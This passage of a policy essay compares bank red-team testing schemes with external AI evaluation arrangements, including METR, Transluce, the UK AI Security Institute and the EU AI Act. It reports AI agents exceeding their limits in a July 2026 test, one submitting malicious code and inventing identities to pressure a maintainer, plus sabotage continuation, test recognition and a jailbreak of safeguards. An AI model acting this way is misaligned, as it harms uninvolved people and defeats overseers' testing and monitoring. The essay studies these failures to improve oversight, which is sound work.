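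Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn only about models OpenAI has already released. Outsiders pressed for this kind of access largely because of what models can do before release. OpenAI's board committee will receive all the findings, including those on internal models.

In return, the evaluators have gained the right to describe the restrictions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Readers who know that something is missing, and roughly how much it matters, can at least give the conclusion less weight.

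The importance of the redactions varies greatly. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and found only five redactions. It checked whether Anthropic had labelled them honestly, whether they were reasonably balanced against the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property, and METR considered those labels broadly appropriate, although one passage was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property.

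The redactions were much more serious in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

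The missing evidence concerned a question of public interest. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

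A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in late November. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for Britain and Ireland, refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

A British bank would find it much harder to give its supervisor that answer, because CBEST contracts entitle the supervisor to copies of everything the testers write. A parliamentary committee isn't a supervisor, and Anthropic may have worried about leaks. But the episode shows that an official body could read METR's conclusions without being able to see what they were based on.

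In one respect, the AI arrangements are more open than the banking ones. Anyone can read METR's conclusions about Anthropic, while the Bank of England publishes only combined findings about unnamed firms. Publicity gives evaluators some influence that a bank's red team lacks. But unlike a bank's red team report, the published conclusions can be read by competitors, which gives AI companies a reason to want redactions.

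### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic doesn't pay METR. IT之家 reports that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and is funded by individuals, charities and public bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace.

In this respect, both evaluators are more independent than a bank's red team. But a bank pays its testers more for a larger job, while a nonprofit can spend only what its donors give, and nothing obliges donors to fund a large investigation of each developer every year. The evaluators also still depend on the companies for access, so an unpaid evaluator that wants to be invited back has some of the same reasons to be gentle as a company that wants to be hired again.

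Anthropic has also hired the consulting company Accenture to evaluate Anthropic from the inside. In the same announcement, it said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Pooled funding is close to what the researchers used in Gujarat. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company they evaluate. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including by funding them.

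Conflicts of interest can also come from other business between a developer and its tester. Before the pilot, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That may be what OpenAI's researchers need, but it has little in common with an independent test. OpenAI's protocols do cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts.

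### Britain's AI Security Institute

Bank supervisors leave the attacking to outside companies, but in 2023 the British government set up its own team of AI testers, now called the AI Security Institute. The institute is part of the government's science ministry, and its staff test models themselves, study testing methods, and work with developers before release.

Its independence is easier to defend than a private evaluator's, because taxpayers fund it and no developer chooses its staff. It can also build up experience by testing models from several companies, a kind of comparison that only the authorities can make in banking.

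The institute also takes on the risk of accidents during testing, a risk that bank supervisors leave with the bank. In July 2026, for instance, a model it was testing submitted malicious code to a real software project.

The main gap is authority, because the government gave the institute no legal power to demand an unreleased model or to order a developer to fix one. The institute can decide what it would like to test, but it needs the developer's agreement to test anything unreleased. If it finds a dangerous weakness, it can tell the company, warn ministers and, within the limits of its agreements, inform the public. The Bank of England has less of this kind of technical skill, but it can put pressure on a bank that ignores a finding.

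### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

The EU has done the reverse and started with the legal power. Article 92 of its AI Act allows the Commission, through its AI Office, to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission can do this to check whether a developer is obeying the Act, if the information the developer has supplied isn't enough. It can also investigate systemic risks that the most capable models may pose to the EU as a whole, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

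The Commission can carry out the evaluation with its own staff or appoint outside experts, who must be qualified and independent of AI developers. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its obligations or to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. On paper, the Commission's powers are stronger than those behind a British bank test, because the same authority can choose the testers, pay them and act on what they find.

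The Act leaves important details to implementing rules, including how the Commission selects experts and involves them in an evaluation. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical assistance with AI safety, divided by type of risk, such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. Its enforcement powers over these models began only on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time for a body of practice like CBEST's to develop.

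Unlike DORA, Article 92 of the AI Act sets no testing schedule, and the Commission needs a reason to evaluate a model. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, covers routine outside testing. Developers that sign it promise to use qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The second exception resembles the one for banks that can't find qualified testers, but a bank has to discuss it with its test manager first.

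### The arrangements compared

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's assessors | AI Security Institute | European Commission, Article 92 | CBEST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the tester | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also screened Transluce's staff | The institute | The Commission | The bank, from a register |
| Who pays | METR's donors | Nobody pays Transluce, but OpenAI covers its costs | Taxpayers | The Commission | The bank |
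| Who sets the scope | METR, within the access it has | Agreed between them; OpenAI controls access | The institute, with the developer's agreement for unreleased models | The Commission, within the Act | The supervisor and the bank |
| Who sees the full result | METR and Anthropic | For Transluce's findings, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | The institute | The Commission | The bank; the supervisor sees most of it |
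| Who can compel repairs | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation | Nobody | The Commission | The supervisor |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release. This power was one of the conditions on which Delaware's attorney general approved the company's new structure in October 2025. The committee could therefore act on Transluce's complete findings, while Anthropic has not promised to do as much with METR's. But the public would have to trust a committee of the organisation that controls the company.

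### Proposals to license or accredit evaluators

None of these evaluators had to pass an exam or join a register. EconoTimes quotes Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, as saying that access isn't enough without suitable expertise, and that results are hard to compare if everyone uses different methods. Evaluators also have to protect the secrets they learn. METR (2026) disclosed that it had two security incidents that year. In March attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information leaked. It deserves credit for reporting what it called near-misses, but the incidents show why CREST reviews a testing company's data security before accrediting it.

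Four proposals would go some way towards a formal system, each with a different idea of what to approve.

*Regulatory Markets* (Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, 2023) proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy the services of one of them. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum level of risk, and the private regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them. A regulator that failed could lose its licence. The private regulators would have a much larger role than CREST's members, because they would oversee developers as well as test them. But each developer would still choose and pay its overseer, so the scheme would depend on how well the government supervised the regulators. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to buy these services.

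In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) focus on auditors whom the audited company hasn't invited. They compare audits in finance, health care and environmental protection, and propose a national board to oversee and accredit auditors of algorithms. They also want rules on access and on what must happen after an audit, and doubt that audits alone would hold anyone to account. Of the four proposals, this one most directly addresses the weakness of the present arrangements, which let developers refuse access to outside auditors.

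In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues focus on the rigour of the audit. They define four assurance levels, from a time-limited examination of particular systems to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. A CREST accreditation describes the testing firm, whereas an assurance level would show how deep its work went. Such a level would have been useful in November 2026, when "embedded" was used for both METR's broad access at Anthropic and Transluce's much narrower access at OpenAI.

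The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is the most cautious proposal. It covers the whole market for checking AI systems, including ordinary business software, and starts with the people who do the checking. A group of professional bodies and other organisations would develop a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills required, which could later support professional certification. Companies that do the checking would not be accredited until better standards exist.

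That caution is reasonable. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An examiner writing a test for AI evaluators would therefore struggle to decide on the right answers.

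None of the four appears to be modelled on CBEST or TIBER-EU. Financial audit is the more common comparison, while Anthropic draws its comparison with resident examiners, who are closer to the ECB's inspectors than to a red team. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries and suggests that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims by the developer.

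The evaluators have started to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work, and Transluce will use it to document its time at OpenAI. AEF-1 resembles the code of conduct that DORA accepts in place of accreditation, but DORA also requires references, insurance and an official who checks them.

### What AI already has from the banking schemes, and what it lacks

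AI developers already work with outside specialists who can examine systems the public never sees. These evaluators write reports, can disclose the limits of their access, and have somewhere to take disputes. Britain has public officials with the technical skill to question such reports, and the EU has an authority that can demand access and order changes. Each of these arrangements has a counterpart in CBEST or TIBER-EU.

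No single arrangement for testing AI developers combines access, skill and authority. METR has deep access to Anthropic but no authority over it, the AI Security Institute has the skill but needs developers' permission, and the European Commission has the authority but has barely begun to use it. A threat-led bank test combines the supervisor's authority with the testers' skill.

The biggest gap in AI testing is the lack of an official like the test manager in bank tests, who could approve the scope, reject an unsuitable evaluator and see the evidence behind a redacted conclusion. AI developers also have no fixed interval between tests and no duty to send an authority a dated list of repairs. Evaluators have no common register and no minimum experience requirement. The published terms do not provide for a separate company to decide which threats to simulate, or for secret tests of the staff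 who would have to notice a misbehaving model. The METR employee's three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's monitoring show that testers can do some of this work, but Anthropic was free to decide whether to allow the attacks.

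## Would the same arrangement work for AI?

A threat-led test of an AI developer could examine the developer's own security, such as whether a thief could copy its most advanced model. It could also examine the behaviour of the model and its safeguards, such as whether the model would help a criminal or attack a stranger's computers to finish a task.

Ravensby is an invented AI developer. Suppose a supervisor has the same powers over Ravensby as the Bank of England has over Wexcombe, and orders one test of each kind.

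### A test of Ravensby's security

The supervisor names protecting the model's weights as the critical function. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model without the developer's filters. The threat intelligence provider writes a scenario in which hackers working for a hostile state break into one of Ravensby's software suppliers and use the supplier's connection to Ravensby to look for the weights.

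The control team consists of a senior executive, the head of security and an engineer who can halt the test if it endangers other work. They place a dummy file beside the real weights, and the testers' goal, or "flag", is to copy it. The blue team is the staff who watch Ravensby's network. Afterwards, the remediation plan might give Ravensby a month to restrict the supplier's access and six months to check all its other suppliers.

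This test is like Wexcombe's, but the target is model weights instead of money. The main difference is that a bank can sometimes recover stolen money, while Ravensby could never be sure of recovering every copy of its weights. That is a reason to make the test stricter, but not to change its method.

### A test of the model's behaviour

Ravensby also uses its model as an agent, working through long tasks by itself. Here the critical function is keeping agents within their limits. In the scenario, an agent that can't finish a task by permitted means attacks an outside company to get what it needs. The test uses an imitation company inside a sealed network. The red team captures the flag if the agent attacks the imitation company and Ravensby's monitoring doesn't stop it within ten minutes.

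The control team needs someone who can make the task look like routine work. The blue team is the staff and software that monitor the agents. The remediation plan might include narrower permissions, faster alerts and some retraining of the model.

| | Wexcombe | Ravensby's security | Ravensby's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical function | High-value payments | Safekeeping of the weights | Keeping agents within their limits |
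| Scenario | Criminals enter through a supplier | A hostile state enters through a supplier | An agent that is stuck attacks an outsider |
| Who attacks | The red team | The red team | The model, without instructions to do so |
| Flag | A position from which to approve a false payment | A copy of the dummy file | An attack that the monitoring fails to stop |
| Blue team | The bank's defenders | The developer's defenders | Staff and software that monitor agents |
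| Main repair | Restrict suppliers' access | Restrict suppliers' access | Limit permissions, improve monitoring, perhaps retrain |

The row about the attacker shows where the AI case differs from banking. The red team plays the criminal at Wexcombe, whereas at Ravensby it sets up an opportunity and waits to see what the model does.

Misuse falls somewhere in between. If the red team plays a criminal customer who tries to talk the model past its safeguards, the test again has a human attacker, and the flag is an answer the safeguards should have blocked.

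The argument for copying the banking arrangement needs seven premises:

1. Skilled testers exist outside both the supervisor and the developer.
2. Testers can write the feared harm as a scenario with a flag.
3. The tested party can be kept unaware of the test.
4. Testing on live systems is safe enough.
5. A supervisor can judge work that it could not do itself.
6. Repairs last until the next test.
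7. Someone can compel the repairs.

### Testers from outside

The companies that run simulated attacks on banks could run them on Ravensby too. They would have to learn how an AI developer stores and moves its weights, but they would find much the same weaknesses there as in other organisations, such as careless helpdesks and accounts with too much access.

Fewer people can test a model's behaviour, though some are clearly good at it. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, finding a "universal jailbreak", a general way past the safeguards against dangerous requests about hacking, took six hours of expert work.

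But those experts work for the government. Developers rely on the same few private evaluators, and METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A scheme that was compulsory for every large developer would soon run out of private evaluators.

The supervisor could employ more testers itself, as Britain already does. Bank supervisors have avoided this, partly because they would then be responsible for any accidents. An AI supervisor has more reason to accept that responsibility, since it would need people with the same skills to judge tests done by others.

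### From a feared harm to a flag

Theft and misuse make good scenarios because it is clear whether the red team obtained the file or the forbidden answer. A model's own misbehaviour is harder to test. UK AISI explains that ordinary evaluations measure what a model can do, while tests for misbehaviour must determine whether it will misbehave when it has the chance. A capable model might also misbehave only when it was sure to succeed. If Ravensby's agent leaves the imitation company alone, the testers have learned only what it did in that situation.

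Models are easier to test than banks in one respect, because testers can repeat a scenario hundreds of times. In one set of tests, UK AISI measured how often models continued an act of sabotage. Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. If a behaviour has a 3% chance of appearing in each run, testers who do only ten runs would miss it about three times in four. They would need roughly 100 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

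Being able to repeat the tests also makes it easier to check the testers' work. A second team at Ravensby could rerun a random fifth of the scenarios within days, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.

Even so, more runs can't cover a situation that nobody thought of. The most promising way round this is a control evaluation, which tests the safeguards instead of the model's inclinations. The red team tells the model to misbehave inside a sealed network, and the flag is to get past Ravensby's permissions and monitoring. This has an attacker and a clear result, as a bank test does, and it doesn't depend on guessing what the model would do if left alone.

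The arrangement depends on the red team being at least as inventive as a misbehaving model would be. That assumption becomes less likely to hold as models improve.

### Secrecy from people and from models

Ravensby can hide a test from its staff the same way a bank can. The control team would also have to keep its plans off any system that the company's agents can search.

Hiding a test from the model is much harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts. A later, stricter measure counts only cases in which the model's internal state linked this suspicion to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this figure was 43% for Mythos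 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for not showing how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

Suppose, using invented numbers, one model in five has a dangerous tendency. A scenario exposes it 60% of the time if the model doesn't recognise the test, but only 10% of the time if it does.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of exposing a dangerous model | Chance that a model is dangerous after a clean test |
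| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 9% |
| 40% | 40% | 13% |
| All | 10% | 18% |

In the last row, the supervisor learns almost nothing from the clean test, since the chance was 20% to begin with. More scenarios would help if recognition were a matter of luck, but much less if the model had learned to spot something that all the scenarios have in common.

A bad test result keeps most of its value as evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated a test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models produced similar but less marked results. Järviniemi and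 colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence despite such reasoning.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5, but that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the test. A test manager reading one summary at the end of a project would be unlikely to settle that question.

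Testers can make their scenarios more realistic so that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built scenarios that the tested models could not reliably tell from real use. This is the strongest evidence that a test can be kept secret from the model, but those models predate the latest rise in test recognition, so testers would have to keep showing that newer models can't reliably recognise their tests. Supervisors could also study records of the agents' ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise, but they would then have to wait for a model to misbehave in real use.

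Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it suspects a test. If Claude did so, it would no longer matter whether it could recognize one. The supervisor would still need a way to check that Claude behaves the same in both cases, and an ordinary test can't show this.

### The July 2026 incident

Only people take part in the attack on Wexcombe, and they must stop at the limits set in their contracts, whereas an AI model under test might not stop at the limits set for it.

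In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having AI agents search them for a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The institute had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability.

In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the task and took 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being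 alert.

The institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. Nothing had been monitoring the evaluation itself.

UK AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agents' persistence with a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also broke the limits in runs without that mistake. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet for attacks, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

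Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same basic account. It reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and that open internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. At that rate, about 21%, a single run would probably have missed the problem. The runs weren't fully independent, however, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

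Earlier tests had given little warning. In June, Anthropic had described Mythos 5's behaviour in the company's own alignment tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an older model. The contrast with the institute's findings shows how much a result can depend on the situation testers choose. It doesn't prove that Anthropic had been careless, because the institute's conditions were unusual.

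### Whether live tests are safe enough

Other testers had similar accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computers after a mistake in an outside evaluator's set-up connected the models to the internet. Meta also disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access, which the model used to exploit a weakness at another company.

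Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring, and that nobody should test without it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the institute's experiment good science and reasonable practice, though his organisation does this kind of testing and so has an interest in keeping it respectable. The two views are compatible, because it can be reasonable to allow open internet access in such a test but unreasonable to leave the test unwatched for days.

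UK AISI now accepts the stricter principle that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). Testers must now justify internet access each time. The institute is also building monitoring that can block an action during a test, and adding checks that the intended solution works.

These precautions can probably make a behavioural test safe enough. But a sealed imitation of the internet is less realistic than the real one, so a model may be more likely to recognise the test. Each added precaution therefore makes it a little harder to keep the test secret from the model, and the supervisor would have to decide how to balance safety against secrecy.

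The risk also falls on different people. Wexcombe agrees to its test and prepares its back-ups, but the software maintainer in July hadn't agreed to anything and didn't know that a test was under way. A bank's live test is defensible in large part because the bank accepts the risk, and Ravensby can't accept a risk on behalf of strangers.

The security test doesn't have this problem. A clumsy red team could interrupt Ravensby's services or ruin an expensive training run, but the control team can plan for these risks as a bank's control team does.

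### Judging work that the supervisor could not do

A supervisor's cyber specialists could judge the attack on Ravensby's network with little extra training. They could also judge a jailbreak, because they could read the forbidden answer. But they might not be able to tell whether a team had searched competently for a hidden tendency in a model.

Nobody seems to have tested officials on that, but a study of expert judgement comes fairly close. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers rating each proposal from 1 to 5. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

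| Judgements compared | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers before discussion | 53% |
| Researchers after discussion, counting only strongly confident judgements | 68% |
| Researchers on the final 92 pairs, where the scores differed by at least two points | 77% (estimate) |
| Best AI model, Fable 5, on the same 92 pairs | 60% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so on first reading, one experienced researcher's preference between two proposals barely predicted another's. The 77% is for pairs chosen because one researcher saw a clear difference, and it combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Most AI models did no better than chance.

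The study bears on the premise only indirectly. The researchers judged plans, whereas a test manager also judges the finished test. They spent about six minutes reading and scoring each proposal and four minutes discussing it, while a test manager has months and can question the red team. The researchers could also agree with each other and still be wrong. They were able to do the work themselves, so the study can't show how well an official who lacked that ability would judge it.

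The study by Baig and colleagues still gives reason to doubt that a single official could reliably reject a poor test of a model. It put 17% of the disagreements down to one researcher misreading the proposal, which a careful official could avoid. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. AI safety has fewer settled standards than bank security for resolving such differences.

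The results are also evidence against using an AI model to fill the gap, at least for now. They give more support to panels, in which a supervisor could ask several specialists to judge a test separately, state how confident they are, and then discuss their differences. In the study, discussion and filtering by confidence together raised agreement by 15 percentage points. The panel would need members who still do such tests themselves, which is another reason for a supervisor to have its own testers.

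### A three-year cycle and a new model every few months

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by 11 November, when Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the latest version in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. At that rate, about 14 new versions would appear during DORA's three years between tests. If a test started in June 2026 and took as long as the average CBEST project, it would end between March and June 2027, and its report would cover a model at least two versions old.

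This hardly affects the security test. If Ravensby restricts its supplier's access, that protects the next model's weights as well as the current one's. Three years between tests may still be too long for a fast-growing company, but the supervisor could shorten the interval.

Repairs to a model's behaviour may not carry over to its successor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its own assessment that a model's abilities and inclinations could change suddenly with scale. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, six days after publication, to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. That caution would apply even more strongly to a successor model.

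The supervisor could test every release. A full threat-led test would take too long, but many behavioural scenarios run quickly once written, so the supervisor could keep the ones that earlier models failed and run them on each new model. It would have to keep them secret from Ravensby, or the company might train the model to pass those particular tests. That secrecy would be hard to reconcile with giving the tested firm a full report so that it can make repairs. The supervisor would therefore have to describe each weakness but withhold some variations on the scenario.

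The Institute for Security and Technology considers testing before release necessary but no longer sufficient as the main means of control. It would rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and requiring developers to renew their authorisation regularly.

Standing access for outside evaluators, of the kind METR has at Anthropic, is probably the best way to keep up with the pace of releases, but it has little in common with a threat-led test. An evaluator who works at Ravensby all year can't surprise anyone, and may come to share the staff's assumptions. An occasional secret test would still be useful for checking what stays in place from one model to the next, such as the monitoring, the agents' permissions and the staff who answer alerts.

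### Orders that a developer could carry out

Unlike Britain's institute, the European Commission has legal power to order changes to a model. Even a supervisor with full powers would need to know which changes to order.

The security test poses no difficulty, because an inspector can check whether Ravensby has obeyed a clear instruction such as "Restrict this supplier's access by March." Safeguards against misuse are nearly as simple. After UK AISI found the jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. According to Transformer, the institute could not properly test the final configuration. A supervisor with authority over the release could have made OpenAI wait until the institute had finished checking.

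There may be no equivalent order for a bad tendency in the model itself. Ravensby could retrain its model and find that the tendency no longer appeared in the tested scenario, but not know whether it remained elsewhere. Ravensby could promise to remove it completely by a set date, but perhaps nobody would know how to do that.

The supervisor could instead order a limit on what the model may do. Ravensby might have to withdraw its agents' internet access, serve fewer customers or postpone the release until a further test. These orders are enforceable and don't require anyone to understand why the model misbehaved. They are also expensive for the developer, which would argue that competitors in other countries faced no such delay. A supervisor that had to defend the order in court would want stronger evidence than one bad run in a simulated network.

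### The strongest case on each side

Supporters of a transfer can start with the developer's security, where only the last premise is in serious doubt and legislators could fix that. For models, they can argue that an imperfect test should be compared with the present arrangement, in which developers mostly decide what outsiders may examine. Outside testers found a serious weakness in GPT-5.5 in six hours of work. The supervisor could also address several of the failing premises by employing its own testers, who could relieve the shortage, judge other people's tests and run short tests at each release. And when a model fails a test, the result is informative even if many passes are not, so a scheme that catches a few dangerous models might be worth having.

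Opponents can reply that these remedies replace the arrangement they are supposed to rescue. The original is an occasional secret attack by a company that the tested firm hires, and little of it remains once there are government testers, standing access and a check at every release. The banking label can also do harm. If a red team fails to get into Wexcombe, the supervisor at least knows that someone was trying to break in. Ravensby's model may behave well only because it recognised the test, but ministers and customers would still hear that it had passed the kind of test that banks take. Few people can do this testing, and those who spent a year producing that reassurance could have examined several newer models instead.

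The opponents have the better argument about a model's inclinations, but their argument about its safeguards is weaker, because a red team can attack Ravensby's monitoring and permissions without knowing what the model would do by itself. How useful such an attack is depends on whether safeguards can contain a model that is trying to get past them. A threat-led test can help to find out, as long as the red team can imitate such a model convincingly. If models become much better at getting past safeguards than the testers are, a red team's failed attack will no longer be good evidence that the safeguards would hold.
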